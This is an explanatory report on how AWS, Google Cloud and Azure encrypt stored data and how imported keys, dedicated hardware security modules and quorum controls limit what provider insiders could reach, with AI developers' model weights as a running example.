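# Customer-held encryption keys and cloud-provider insiders

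## How cloud providers encrypt stored data, and which of their staff could reach it

A cloud provider rents out storage and computers that it owns and runs. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure are among the largest, and their customers include developers of artificial intelligence. All three encrypt stored files, usually by default, and in the default arrangement the provider also holds the keys. A customer who would rather not depend on that arrangement can manage part of the encryption by setting the rules for a key inside the provider's systems, generating a key elsewhere and importing it, renting key hardware that serves no other customer, or keeping the key outside the provider's systems.

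One reason for customers to hold their own encryption keys is the risk of a provider insider, an employee or contractor of the cloud provider who misuses the access their job gives them. Google Cloud itself writes that highly privileged employees with temporarily elevated permissions "pose a higher insider risk". How much a customer's own key helps against an insider depends on that person's job, because a technician who swaps disks handles encrypted data, while an engineer who debugs a database may see it decrypted.

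### Data at rest, in transit and in use

The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry body, sorts data into three states: in transit across a network, at rest in storage, and in use while a machine processes it. Encryption protects data well in the first two states. A sender encrypts data before transmission and the receiver decrypts it, while a storage system encrypts data before writing it to disk and decrypts it when reading it.

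Data in use is harder to protect because, for ordinary computation, it must be decrypted in memory before a processor or accelerator can work on it. Encryption replaces numbers with bits that look random, so a chip that multiplied two encrypted numbers would produce nothing usable. Homomorphic encryption, a family of schemes that permits arithmetic on encrypted data, is an exception, but the ordinary cloud services discussed here do not use it. Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications* describes a routine case in which a customer runs a query in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. BigQuery must decrypt the data to analyse it, so it sends a decryption request to the key manager. The European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, warns that someone without authority could read or alter data while a cloud service processes it in clear text.

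### One file and two keys

Suppose a developer stores a 10-gigabyte file, F, with a cloud provider. The provider's storage service obtains a data key, D, which is 256 random bits, or 32 bytes. It encrypts F under D. The provider's key service then encrypts D under a root key, R, which it keeps to itself. Writing E for encryption, with the key as a subscript, the storage service saves this pair:

E_D(F) and E_R(D)

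The first item is about as large as the file. The second is a short string. The storage service can keep them next to each other on the same disk, because neither is readable without R. Engineers call this envelope encryption. Reading the file back takes three steps:

1. The storage service sends E_R(D) to the key service.
2. The key service checks that the caller has permission to use R, decrypts the short string and returns D.
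3. The storage service decrypts E_D(F) with D and passes F to whoever asked for it.

AWS's *Generate data keys* describes the same exchange for customers who want to run it in their own programs, and tells them to remove the plaintext data key from memory as soon as possible after using it.

Two keys are more practical than one because of a size limit. AWS's *Basic concepts* gives 4 kilobytes as the most that can be encrypted directly under a root key, which is too small for a 10-gigabyte file but ample for a 32-byte data key. The hierarchy also limits the damage from a stolen data key. Google Cloud splits stored data into chunks of up to several gigabytes and gives each chunk its own data key, so a stolen one opens only one chunk. A customer who disables the root key, however, makes everything beneath it inaccessible, as Microsoft notes.

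The root key R stays in place, but the key service sends out the data key D in plaintext whenever a service needs it and does not already have it in memory. Microsoft acknowledges that services also cache data keys locally for speed. Anyone who has D and the encrypted file E_D(F) can recover the file without using R again. Controlling R therefore gives control over future decryptions, but not over data keys already released or files already decrypted and copied.

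### The key service and its hardware

A key service stores root keys and uses them on request. According to AWS, requests to its key management service, AWS KMS, arrive at web-facing hosts that check the caller's credentials and the key's policy, and a fleet of hardware security modules (HSMs) sits behind those hosts. An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally and does not release them in plaintext. AWS says that, for storage between uses, an HSM exports each root key only in encrypted form, under another key that exists only in HSM memory and that AWS normally replaces every day. AWS also says that an HSM erases its memory if it leaves its working state, intentionally or not.

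Some keys never enter an HSM. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* describes a software level that is cheaper to run than the HSM level. At the software level, the key service's servers decrypt the root key and perform the cryptography in software. This matters to a customer worried about insiders, because a key in the memory of a general-purpose server has the same weaknesses as any other data in use.

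Four arrangements for the root key recur across the providers:

| Root key | Who generates it | Where it is | Who decides on its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed | The provider | The provider's key service | The provider |
| Customer-managed | The key service, at the customer's request | The provider's key service | The customer |
| Imported (bring your own key, BYOK) | The customer | The provider's key service, plus any copy the customer keeps | The customer |
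| External (hold your own key, HYOK) | The customer | A key manager outside the provider's infrastructure | The customer, who can add a check at that key manager |

Under Google's default encryption, Google Cloud may protect several customers' data with the same root keys, which customers cannot see or control. AWS's equivalent is the "AWS owned key". It belongs to an account that the storage or database service manages, and AWS says the service's operators can manage the key's usage permissions. With a customer-managed key, the customer controls those permissions and gets a log of each use.

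Vendors' labels do not exactly match the table. Microsoft treats an imported key as a type of customer-managed key, and Google's customer-managed label also covers external keys. The label "customer-managed" means that the customer administers the key, regardless of who possesses it.

Under all of these options, the provider's services do the bulk decryption. In one arrangement Microsoft lists, the customer controls both the keys and the hardware that holds them, but Azure's services still encrypt and decrypt the data. With client-side encryption, the customer instead encrypts a file before uploading it, so the storage service only ever has ciphertext. This works well for an archive, but if the customer wants to compute on the file in the same cloud, the plaintext appears in the memory of a rented machine.

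### Five positions an insider could hold

A cloud provider's staff fall into five positions, defined by what they can access rather than by job title. One person may hold two positions, and two people may combine their access. Most public knowledge about these positions comes from the providers' own documents, which describe how the systems are meant to work and are weaker evidence of how they behave when a determined insider attacks them.

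*Storage and backup staff* look after disks, replicas and backup copies. They can get hold of E_D(F) and E_R(D), possibly together. Microsoft says encryption at rest protects against an attack in which someone mishandles a server's hard drive during maintenance, takes it away and tries to read it on another computer. The thief gets only ciphertext. The same is true of backups, which Google Cloud says stay encrypted throughout the backup process. This protection exists even when the provider holds the root key, so a customer who takes over the key adds less here than one might expect. An engineer who can alter or debug the running storage program has a better chance of reading the data than staff who handle only stored bytes, because that program processes plaintext.

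*Key-service operators* run the hosts and HSMs that hold R. Even if they obtained R, they would still need the stored pair of ciphertexts, or a colleague who could supply it. The providers say R is also hard to obtain. AWS's *Internal communication security* describes commands that a quorum of operators must sign, so that no single operator can change an HSM's critical protections. Google Cloud states that no employee has access to unencrypted customer key material, and that engineers who can reach the key database find only encrypted keys. However, Google Cloud keeps a backup of the master key at the top of its hierarchy on secure devices in safes in several locations, and a few employees can open those safes.

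*Service engineers* can make a provider's service request a decryption. They never handle R and do not need to, because the service already has permission to use it. Google Cloud lists support requests, debugging, backups, outages and investigations of fraud or abuse among the reasons a Google employee might start an operation that uses a customer's key. Google Cloud's *Overview of administrative access controls* also counts it as human access when a person reaches content through an automated path. The key service receives a correctly formed request from an authorised caller, and cryptography cannot check whether the request was made for an honest purpose.

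Procedures have to fill that gap. Google Cloud says its staff cannot access customer data without a valid justification and a second person's approval. Customers can also pay to require their own approval, although engineers can reach the data without it during an outage. AWS relies more on technical controls. Its services must present cryptographic proof that the customer authorised an operation, and AWS says no "super-user key" lets one service into a customer's resources in another without the customer's implicit authorisation. For example, a customer can use what AWS calls a grant to let a service use a key for background work without a fresh signed request each time. AWS limits its strongest claim, that operators have no technical means of access, to a list of core services that includes AWS KMS and its rented virtual machines. For internal systems that may store or process customer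 data, it describes extra controls on access when staff need to troubleshoot. Both companies therefore probably have staff who could reach customer data, though the scope of that access is narrower at AWS if its description is accurate.

*Host administrators* manage the physical server's operating system or its hypervisor, the program that divides one server into several virtual machines. A customer's decrypted data is in that server's memory. AWS notes that an administrator has full access to the system on a conventional hypervisor, but says its own Nitro System has no mechanism for anyone to log in to a host or read a virtual machine's memory. This claim is more believable because the design makes debugging harder. When a subtle fault appears, AWS staff sometimes cannot debug it in place and must work with the customer to reproduce it on separate hardware. Customers who do not want to rely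 on the provider's design can use confidential computing, processor features that encrypt a workload's memory and isolate it from the host's software and administrators.

*People with physical access* rack, cable, repair and replace the servers. They could attach a probe to the wires between processor and memory, swap a memory module or connect to a debugging port, and a ban on logging in does not stop any of that. Research on confidential computing has come to treat them separately from host administrators. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads across many machines, notes that the same company usually fills both roles in a cloud. It treats that company as trusted when it keeps the hardware and untrusted when it operates the hypervisor. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) likewise divides the provider into a host manager and a hardware provider, and assumes that nobody at the provider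 mounts a physical attack. This trust depends on controls over entry to the data centre. Google Cloud describes badge readers, iris scanners, a ban on all bags except inspected clear ones, and special permission for electronic devices that could record data. AWS grants entry for a limited time and to a specified layer of the building. Such rules make it hard to carry in a probe, but they do less to stop someone whose job is to open the servers.

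### What an AI developer has at stake

A model's weights are the numbers that training produced, saved as one or more files. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a proposal for hiding weights inside accelerator memory, describes them as months of engineering and millions of dollars of computing in compact form. A thief who copies the weights can run the model, adapt it or sell access to it at negligible extra cost. The developer cannot undo the copying by changing a key afterwards, so an insider needs to succeed only once.

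Weights also stay in use for an unusually long time. An accelerator, typically a graphics processor, loads them when a service starts and reads them again for each piece of output. Jain and colleagues stress that the weights stay in the accelerator's memory, unchanged and in plaintext, for as long as the model serves requests, on hardware that the cloud provider physically controls. The root key may be used only once, at start-up, and its log could then record no further use for weeks while the decrypted weights remain in memory. Google Cloud says its own key-approval control governs only the transition from data at rest to data in use.

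An AI developer choosing among imported keys, dedicated hardware and an external key manager can compare them by asking what each of these groups could still get under each option: storage and backup staff, key-service operators, service engineers, host administrators and people with physical access.

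## Keys the customer imports into the provider's key service

A customer who imports a root key generates it on their own equipment and loads a copy into the provider's key service. The service then uses that copy just as it would use a key it had generated itself, so importing, usually called "bring your own key", protects less against provider insiders than the name might suggest. It does give the customer a few powers they wouldn't have with a provider-generated key, and one of them is dangerous if someone steals the customer's credentials.

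### How an import works

The root key R has to cross the internet and pass through the provider's web servers without anybody reading it on the way. Providers use public-key encryption for this. The key service generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and gives the customer the public one, known as the wrapping key. Anyone can encrypt with the wrapping key, but decryption takes the private key. AWS's *Create a KMS key with imported key material* gives the steps in this order:

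1. The customer creates an empty key in AWS KMS. It has an identifier and a policy but no key material, and its origin setting, "external", stops AWS KMS from generating any.
2. The customer downloads a wrapping key and an import token, a small file that ties the upload to that particular empty key.
3. On their own system, the customer generates R, which is 32 random bytes, and encrypts it with the wrapping key.
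4. The customer uploads the result together with the token, and can set an expiry date.

The customer encrypts the key material with a public wrapping key and uploads it. One of AWS's hardware security modules (HSMs) decrypts it with the matching private key, then encrypts it again for storage under a symmetric key that exists in plaintext only in the HSMs' memory. According to AWS's *Protecting imported key material*, the key material never leaves the HSM in plaintext after that.

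The wrapping key and token are valid for 24 hours. AWS's *Step 2* recommends the longest of three RSA key lengths, 4,096 bits. RSA is a public-key method whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. R's expiry date can be up to 365 days away, according to AWS's *Step 4*. On that date, AWS KMS deletes its copy of R, and everything encrypted under R is inaccessible until the customer imports the same R again.

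Google Cloud customers import a key through an "import job", which supplies the wrapping key and expires after three days. The imported key becomes a new version of an existing key, as Google Cloud's *Import a key version into Cloud KMS* describes. Automatic rotation is off by default for imported keys. If a customer turns it on, Google generates the new versions, which then replace the imported version as the default. Google Cloud's *Quantum-safe key import* describes an import-only setting that prevents this.

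On Azure, the customer creates the wrapping key pair, which Microsoft calls a key exchange key, inside their own key vault. In the procedure in Microsoft's *Configure Bring your own key (BYOK)*, the customer's own HSM also generates a temporary symmetric key. The temporary key encrypts R, and the key exchange key encrypts the temporary key. The customer's HSM must therefore allow keys to be exported in encrypted form, which Microsoft says manufacturers typically disable for security. AWS, by contrast, does not require R to come from an HSM and accepts 32 bytes generated on a laptop.

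### What changes for an insider

Importing a key changes very little about what most of the provider's staff can access. Storage and backup staff still have only ciphertext. A service engineer who could make a storage service request a decryption can still do so, because the service needs the same permission whether AWS or the customer generated R. Host administrators and people with physical access deal with machines where the data is already in plaintext, so the origin of the root key doesn't affect their access.

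AWS protects imported keys with the same HSMs as the keys it generates, so what key-service operators can access depends on the design of AWS KMS, not on whether the customer imported the key. These HSMs serve many customers at once, unlike the dedicated hardware a customer can rent.

Importing a key protects customers against an insider who has tampered with the provider's random-number generator to make its keys predictable, because the imported key was generated elsewhere. But it also creates a risk that a key generated inside an HSM never faces. An insider who controlled the server that hands out wrapping keys could substitute their own public key. Customers would then encrypt their key with the insider's public key, and the insider could decrypt it, encrypt it again with the genuine wrapping key and pass it on, so the import would appear to succeed. AWS's instructions for downloading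 the wrapping key don't include a step for confirming that it came from an HSM. Both attacks need considerable access, and it is hard to say which is less likely.

### How AWS KMS restricts its operators

The design of AWS KMS relies mainly on HSMs that do not release keys and on a rule that no single operator can change which HSMs are trusted.

AWS states that there is no mechanism to export plaintext keys. In slides from a customer presentation, AWS (2022) adds that running HSMs have no interface for human operators and accept no software updates while they hold keys. To change the software, AWS must first wipe the HSM, several employees must review the code, and several operators must authorise the installation. However, if a customer asks for a key that works in more than one geographical region, AWS copies it from an HSM in one region to an HSM in another.

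AWS enforces the rule about operators through what it calls a domain, a set of servers, HSMs and operators in one region. Each domain has its own domain keys, which encrypt customers' root keys, so K in the import above is probably a domain key. AWS requires a quorum of operators to sign each command that affects the whole domain. These commands add or remove a trusted member, change the rules for authorising commands, or replace the domain keys. AWS gives every operator a hardware token that contains a private signing key. Two operators sign the command, and the HSM checks each signature against the domain's recorded list of operators, then checks that the signers together satisfy the rule for that command.

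Ordinary use of a customer's key cannot go through this process, because two people would have to sign every time a database opened a file. Instead, requests to encrypt and decrypt travel over authenticated sessions between the web-facing hosts and the HSMs. The quorum rule therefore protects against an operator who tries to extract keys, but not against a service engineer whose request to use a key looks legitimate.

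AWS writes on its security blog that no one, "not even AWS employees", can retrieve a customer's plaintext keys. As third-party evidence, it cites a narrower control from an audit report known as SOC 1, under which no single AWS employee can gain access to the key material. The difference between "no one" and "no single employee" also matters in the formal analysis.

### What the machine-checked proof established

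*A Machine-Checked Proof of Security for AWS Key Management Service* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2019) mathematically analyses part of this design, the protocol that manages domains and their keys. Three of its ten authors worked at AWS, and the others were outside researchers. The proof uses EasyCrypt, a program that checks every step of a cryptographic argument, so a reader has to trust EasyCrypt and the definitions but not the 15,000 lines of reasoning.

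The HSMs in a domain share its state through a file called a domain token rather than communicating directly. The token lists the trusted members and contains the domain keys, encrypted so that each HSM on the list can decrypt them. If an attacker got a false member onto the list, such as a laptop posing as an HSM, the next token would include a copy of the domain keys that the laptop could decrypt.

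The protocol blocks this by requiring at least n operators to vouch for each new member, where n is a setting of the domain. The argument for its safety is by induction. Suppose that every current member is genuine and that any n operators include at least one honest person. An honest operator never vouches for a false HSM, so every new member is genuine. The updated list therefore contains only genuine members, and by the same reasoning so does every later list.

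To turn this into a statement about secrecy, Almeida and colleagues compared the real protocol with an imaginary, ideal encryption service. The ideal service encrypts a string of zeros in place of the customer's data and keeps the real data in a private table, which it consults when someone asks for decryption. Its ciphertexts cannot reveal anything except length. The theorem concerns an attacker who controls the messages between machines, can add and remove hosts and HSMs, and has some dishonest operators as accomplices. Such an attacker can make the system stop responding. The probability of breaking the protocol, however, is smaller than

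2 × ((q_ops + q_hid) × ε_sig + q_dom × ε_aead + ε_cr + ε_mrpke + ε_coll)

Here q_ops, q_hid and q_dom are upper limits on the number of operators, HSMs and domain keys. Four of the ε terms are the probabilities of breaking the digital signatures, the authenticated encryption, the hash function and the method of encrypting to several recipients at once. The last, ε_coll, is the tiny chance that two signing keys coincide. With a hundred operators and HSMs in total, signatures contribute at most two hundred times the probability of forging a signature. If these four components are secure, the total is negligible.

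The result depends on the assumption about operators. If n is 2 and two operators collude, they can sign a false statement that a laptop is an HSM. A real HSM verifies the quorum and adds the laptop, which can then decrypt the domain keys. With those keys and the stored E_K(R), the two operators can recover a customer's root key. This is why "no single employee" is the defensible version of AWS's claim. The proof also assumes that genuine HSMs behave as specified, which in practice means, among other things, that nobody can physically attack one without cutting its power.

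Several things that matter to a customer fall outside the model:

- It covers how AWS KMS protects root keys under domain keys, but not how AWS KMS uses those root keys on a customer's data or decides who may ask.
- It does not include the deletion of keys.
- The machine-checked version does not cover corrupt web-facing hosts, which could reveal customers' data. Almeida and colleagues discuss in an appendix how the argument might extend to them.
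- It is about the protocol, not the roughly 16,500 lines of Java that implement it. Integration tests check the Java against the design, and each change to the code triggers an automatic check that no domain key leaves an interface unencrypted. That check would catch one serious kind of error, but code can pass it and still depart from the protocol.

This is still unusually good evidence by the standards of commercial cloud services. It strongly supports the claim that a lone operator cannot extract keys by manipulating domain membership, at least for the protocol as it stood in 2019. The evidence applies equally to imported keys and keys that AWS generated.

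### What the customer gains, and takes on

AWS's listed reasons for importing a key are mostly about control and record-keeping. A customer may need to show that a key came from a random source that meets a particular standard, or may want to keep the original outside AWS in case of disaster.

The outside copy is for importing the key again. AWS does not support decrypting its ciphertext outside AWS KMS, even with the imported symmetric key, and does not publish the ciphertext format. A customer who leaves AWS therefore cannot simply take the encrypted files and decrypt them with R.

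Customers also have to keep their own copy of R. AWS keeps offline HSMs as a safeguard against a wide-scale loss of keys, but this safeguard does not cover imported keys (AWS, *Durability protection*). After a total loss of power in a region, AWS might be able to restore the key's record but not R. Azure customers now face a similar problem. In *Azure Key Vault HSM Platform One Retirement*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, AdamBell (2026) explained that the company is retiring an older HSM platform. Azure Key Vault does not export keys, so customers of one Microsoft document-protection service who have imported keys on the old platform must find their originals and import them again. The deadline is September 2028, according to a Microsoft notice reposted by PUPUWEB (2026).

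The gain most relevant to insiders is that the customer can have an imported key deleted immediately. A customer can disable an AWS-generated key at once, but R stays in AWS's systems, and permanent deletion requires a waiting period of 7 to 30 days. With an imported key, the customer can have AWS delete R immediately and restore it later from the copy kept outside AWS. An AI developer that suspected trouble at its provider could withdraw the root key for its stored weights this way, although services that already have a data key in memory may keep using it for a time. The developer also has to trust AWS that the deletion is complete, because the formal proof does not cover deletion.

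AWS customers can now rotate an imported key, replacing it with a new one under the same identifier, but older data still depends on the older key. If the customer deletes any of these keys, or lets one expire, AWS KMS stops using all of them until the customer imports the missing one again.

### Ransom by deleted key

Anyone who has the customer's permissions can delete an imported key immediately. HC (2025) demonstrated this in a test environment in *Simulating Ransomware with AWS KMS*, following a method that the security writer Chris Farris had described earlier. The demonstration started from stolen customer credentials with permission to create, import and delete keys, and involved no software flaw or AWS employee.

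HC created an empty key in the victim's account, generated 32 random bytes with an ordinary command-line tool and imported them into the key. AWS does not allow a change of key on a running database, so HC took a snapshot of a database the victim had already encrypted, copied the snapshot and encrypted the copy with the new key. After HC deleted the imported key from AWS KMS, attempts to duplicate the re-encrypted snapshot or restore a database from it failed. The same sequence worked on a virtual disk. In a real attack, the criminal would delete the original database and its older snapshots before deleting the key, and then offer to sell the 32 bytes back.

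If AWS had generated the key, the victim would have had at least a week to notice the scheduled deletion and cancel it. The import feature removes that delay, and AWS cannot recover the key if the attacker has the only copy. The attack needs more permissions than HC's minimum list, which lets an attacker copy and restore a database but not delete one. An attacker who cannot delete the originals has only made an unreadable duplicate. Backups in a separate account that the stolen credentials cannot reach would also limit the damage.

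HC recommends alerts whenever someone imports a key, rotates one on demand or deletes imported key material. Organisations that never import keys are safest with a policy across all their accounts that forbids creating or using such keys. A customer who imports keys as a defence against the provider cannot adopt that policy in full, and has to restrict the permissions to a few administrators and watch them closely. That customer accepts a larger risk from their own staff and from credential thieves in exchange for modestly better protection against the provider's staff.

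### Recorded imports and post-quantum wrapping

Anyone who records E_P(R) during an import and later finds a way to break RSA can recover R. Google Cloud warns of this pattern, "harvest now, decrypt later", because sufficiently powerful quantum computers could break RSA. The 24-hour limit on the wrapping key doesn't protect against this, because it only restricts how long AWS will accept an upload.

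An outsider who taps the network would first have to break the encrypted connection that carried the upload. An insider on the provider's web-facing hosts might not need to, because the connection ends there and E_P(R) may be the only remaining layer of encryption. Either attacker also needs the customer's encrypted files and encrypted data keys. But a root key can protect years of data, and one short recording of the upload would let the attacker decrypt all of it. Importing a new root key later does not protect copies already taken, which remain encrypted under the old one.

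Google Cloud offers imports that use ML-KEM, a post-quantum method designed to withstand quantum computers. Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS release notes* list the feature as a preview from 6 August 2026. The customer's software uses Google's public key to produce a shared secret and a short ciphertext from which only Google can recover that secret. The software then derives a temporary symmetric key from the secret, encrypts R with it, and uploads the encrypted R and the ciphertext. One option, X-Wing, combines ML-KEM with an established elliptic-curve method, so an attacker would have to defeat both.

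The feature works only at Google's software protection level, so a customer who wants Google to keep the imported key in an HSM must still use the older wrapping methods. For a customer worried mainly about Google's staff, losing the HSM would outweigh the added protection against a future quantum computer.

AWS and Microsoft still use RSA in the wrapping step. AWS offers only RSA outside China, and Microsoft requires an RSA key exchange key. However, AWS has added ML-KEM to connections to most AWS KMS endpoints. With a compatible client, the post-quantum connection protects the upload from someone recording traffic on the network, but not from someone reading it at the host where the connection ends.

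Customers who let AWS generate the key avoid sending R over the internet. They still rely on public-key cryptography, because in the protocol that Almeida and colleagues analysed, HSMs encrypt the domain keys to one another with a Diffie–Hellman method, which a large quantum computer could also break. To exploit that, an attacker would have to obtain domain tokens from inside AWS, whereas an import sends its ciphertext over the internet.

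## Dedicated hardware security modules in the provider's data centres

An imported key ends up in HSMs that the provider administers and that also serve other customers. For a higher price, a customer can have a dedicated HSM, either a whole device or an isolated partition of one, and decide who administers it. The hardware stays in the provider's data centre, where the provider's staff power, monitor and usually patch it. A dedicated HSM mainly limits what key-service operators can do, and gives much less protection against an engineer who can make a storage service request a decryption.

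### AWS CloudHSM

AWS CloudHSM gives a customer a cluster of up to 28 HSMs, attached to the customer's private network inside AWS. The customer takes ownership of the cluster by signing a certificate, in a procedure that AWS sets out as follows:

1. The cluster's first HSM produces a certificate signing request, a file that contains its public key.
2. The customer generates a private key, preferably on an offline HSM somewhere else, and signs the request with it.
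3. The customer uploads the signed certificate and their own root certificate, which initialises the cluster.
4. The customer copies the root certificate to every machine that will use the cluster, so that those machines can recognise the genuine HSMs.

According to AWS's *HSM user management with CloudHSM CLI*, the customer also sets the password of the default administrator, who creates the other users. These users are separate from the customer's AWS account users, and AWS says the HSM itself checks their credentials. Someone who stole the account's credentials might therefore delete HSMs through AWS's ordinary interface, but could not log in to one. Customers can require several administrators to approve changes such as creating a user or resetting a password.

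AWS keeps a limited credential for what it calls an appliance user. AWS says this lets it monitor the HSM, take encrypted backups and extract audit logs, but not reach any keys. According to Packt's *Appliance User*, a passage from a training book, this user can also wipe an HSM but cannot add users or change anyone else's password.

An insider might try to get around these limits through backups, which AWS stores. The HSM encrypts each backup before sending it out, and AWS says it does not have the decryption key. AWS also says that an HSM restored from a backup has the same users as the original. An insider who restored one would therefore still need a customer's password.

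The customer can confirm that the HSM is real by checking certificates issued by the HSM hardware and by its manufacturer, which are listed in AWS's *Certificates*. This check is optional and works only before initialisation. If an insider had replaced the HSM with a software imitation, a customer who skipped the check would generate keys on the imitation and could not do the check later. A customer who does the check has indirect evidence about each key, because they asked a verified HSM, over an authenticated connection, to generate the key and mark it as non-exportable.

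### Azure Managed HSM and its security domain

In Azure Key Vault Managed HSM, neither Microsoft's staff nor the customer's staff have the credentials to log in to the HSM. Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM* describes three HSM partitions per customer, in three separate racks. Beside each partition, Microsoft's service software runs in an enclave, a region of memory that Intel's SGX processor feature isolates from the rest of the server. The software generates random credentials there and initialises the partition with them. The customer's administrators then set access rules, which the software applies before passing a request to the HSM.

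If a partition fails, the service builds a replacement without the customer's approval. The new enclave presents an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software is running. A surviving enclave checks that the Managed HSM team's code-signing key signed that software, then sends over the secrets. This keeps the service available, but staff who could sign altered software with that key and deploy it could probably get the secrets sent to their own version. Microsoft says the Managed HSM team controls the key and no other Azure team can sign its code with it.

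Microsoft also says that none of its staff can access customers' keys, "even with physical access" to the machines. That claim depends on SGX, and researchers with physical access to a server have extracted secrets from SGX. For individual keys, Microsoft offers an attestation that the HSM generated the key and uses it within the hardware boundary.

The enclaves' saved secrets can be decrypted only on the processors that saved them, so if Azure loses all three partitions at once, Microsoft cannot rebuild them. The customer can rebuild them with a file called the security domain, which contains the partition's owner key and credentials, the key that protects messages between the HSMs, and an initial backup. The customer must download this file before the service will create any keys. To download it, according to Microsoft's *Quickstart*, the customer supplies between three and ten RSA keys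 and chooses how many of them a recovery will need.

### A recovery with three of five keys

Suppose five employees each have one RSA key pair and the customer has chosen a quorum of three. The service encrypts the security domain under a random symmetric key and splits that key into five shares using Shamir's secret sharing. It then encrypts each share under a different employee's public key.

Shamir's method hides a secret in a curve. In a toy version, the secret is 20 and all arithmetic is modulo 31, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 31. The service picks two random numbers, here 4 and 2, and forms

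f(x) = 20 + 4x + 2x²

The five shares are the values at x = 1 to 5, which are 26, 5, 19, 6 and 28. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three employees can work out f(0), the secret. For employees 1, 3 and 4 the calculation is

2 × 26 − 2 × 19 + 1 × 6 = 20

The multipliers 2, −2 and 1 depend only on which employees take part. Two employees learn nothing about the secret, because each of the 31 possible secrets fits exactly one curve through both of their points. The same argument applies to a real key, which is far too long to guess.

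If a fire destroys the region's HSMs, the customer creates an empty Managed HSM elsewhere and uploads the security domain file. Three of the five employees then present their RSA keys to the new enclave, which recovers the symmetric key and decrypts the file. The backup in the file was made at activation, so the customer presumably has to restore any root keys created later from a more recent backup.

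The customer can lose two of the RSA keys and still recover. If the customer loses a third, the running HSM keeps working, but nobody can rebuild it after a disaster, and Microsoft says it has no way to recover the security domain. Another risk is that someone collects three keys and a copy of the file, so Microsoft recommends generating the keys on an isolated machine and storing them offline, on separate devices in separate places.

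### Google's quorum approval

Google's quorum is for routine administration as well as emergencies. *Introducing Single-tenant Cloud HSM to support more data encryption control* (Bapat and Rad, 2026) announced the service in February 2026 for the United States and the European Union. Google provisions a cluster of partitions for one customer, and the customer's administrators authorise Google to use it. Each administrator creates a private signing key, called a control key, outside Google Cloud, for example on a small hardware token. Google never has these keys.

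Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* gives the example of five administrators, three of whom must approve each maintenance operation. To disable the cluster, one administrator submits a proposal, which expires after 24 hours. Three administrators then sign challenges with their control keys, and one of them uploads the signatures. Someone with the right permission can carry out the proposal only after that. Disabling the cluster revokes Google's access to the partitions, so every key in the cluster stops working until a quorum enables it again. Bapat and Rad describe such operations as rooted in hardware, which suggests that the HSM itself enforces the approval and does not just rely on Google's software to do so.

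The customer must refresh the cluster at least every 730 days, and a refresh needs the quorum. A customer who has lost too many control keys to form a quorum can therefore keep using the cluster for up to two years, after which Google's service disables it and Google Cloud cannot help. Deleting the cluster also needs the quorum, but deleting the Google Cloud project that contains it makes the keys unrecoverable too, so Google recommends a lock on the project. Without that lock, one administrator with broad permissions might destroy the keys without collecting any signatures.

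Google's method for checking a key is the most fully documented of the four. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud HSM architecture*, the HSM signs a statement each time it generates or imports a key, and the customer can verify that statement through certificates from both Google and the HSM's manufacturer. A valid statement shows that the hardware and firmware are genuine and that the key cannot be extracted. For an imported symmetric key, it also shows that the key matches the one the customer wrapped. A Google insider acting alone would have trouble forging a statement because Google doesn't control the manufacturer's certificates. Google's shared HSM service provides the same statements, so a customer who only wants this evidence doesn't need a dedicated HSM.

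### Customer-owned HSMs in Google's racks

Some customers buy the HSMs themselves. Pfanstiel and Sondhi assessed two services under which Google installs customers' HSMs in space it controls, in *Google Bare Metal Rack HSM and Bare Metal HSM*. They work for Coalfire, an assessment firm that Google engaged. Both services require at least four HSMs across two regions. Bare Metal Rack HSM is intended for organisations with 100 or more HSMs, and provides dedicated racks and allows escorted visits. Customers of the smaller service, Bare Metal HSM, share racks and cannot visit.

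Pfanstiel and Sondhi encourage customers to initialise each device on their own premises, put it in transport mode and then ship it. The customer keeps all the administrator credentials and manages the HSM remotely. Because the customer generates the keys directly on a device they bought, they mainly need to verify that nobody has swapped or altered it. Staff at the facility compare its serial number with one the customer sent by a separate route, and look for signs of tampering. Some payment-card uses require a further inspection every quarter. Rack customers can carry out these inspections in person, while others have to ask the facility's staff.

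The assessment is good evidence about locks, visitor logs and the handling of deliveries, which the assessors checked through site visits, interviews and documents between November 2023 and May 2024. They did not report trying to break into an HSM. They also note that staff of the colocation provider, the company that runs the facility, do some of the hands-on work, so the person working on the rack may not be a Google employee.

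### Patching, backups and destruction

The providers keep different powers over the four kinds of HSM. The table is based on descriptions by AWS, Microsoft, Google Cloud, and Pfanstiel and Sondhi.

| | Patches | Backups | Restarts and repairs | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudHSM | AWS installs firmware that needs a signature AWS cannot make | AWS takes encrypted backups daily | AWS replaces failed HSMs | AWS can delete HSMs |
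| Azure Managed HSM | Microsoft patches its service software and the HSM firmware | Microsoft can take backups it cannot read | Microsoft's software replaces failed partitions | Microsoft can delete partitions |
| Google Single-tenant Cloud HSM | Google installs firmware signed by the manufacturer | Google stores the keys in encrypted form | Google maintains the hardware | Deletion through the service needs the customer's quorum |
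| Customer-owned HSM | The customer works with the HSM's vendor | The customer makes any backups | Facility staff can switch it off and on | Facility staff destroy devices they cannot return securely |

An insider who wipes an HSM does not learn any keys, but could make an AI developer's stored weights unreadable if no other copy of the root key exists. CloudHSM customers can export keys in encrypted form and store them elsewhere, unless they created the keys as non-exportable.

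Patching matters more for secrecy because altered firmware could release keys. An insider at AWS or Google would need a signature from outside the company to install such firmware. Microsoft signs Azure's enclave software itself, so protection there depends more on Microsoft's internal controls.

### Compared with a shared key service

A dedicated HSM separates customers from one another, though often less completely than the word "dedicated" suggests. Google's and Microsoft's offerings are partitions, and Microsoft acknowledges that separate Managed HSMs share hardware, with cryptographic isolation between them. A sample certificate in AWS's instructions includes a partition number, which suggests that CloudHSM also uses partitions. Customers can be sure of having a whole device to themselves only if they own it. This separation protects mostly against other customers rather than the provider's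 own staff.

The change in administration matters more for insider risk. Two colluding operators of AWS KMS could in principle recover a customer's root key. In CloudHSM, AWS operators have only the appliance user's powers, and colluding would not give them the customer's passwords. If AWS describes the appliance user accurately, CloudHSM protects customers better against collusion.

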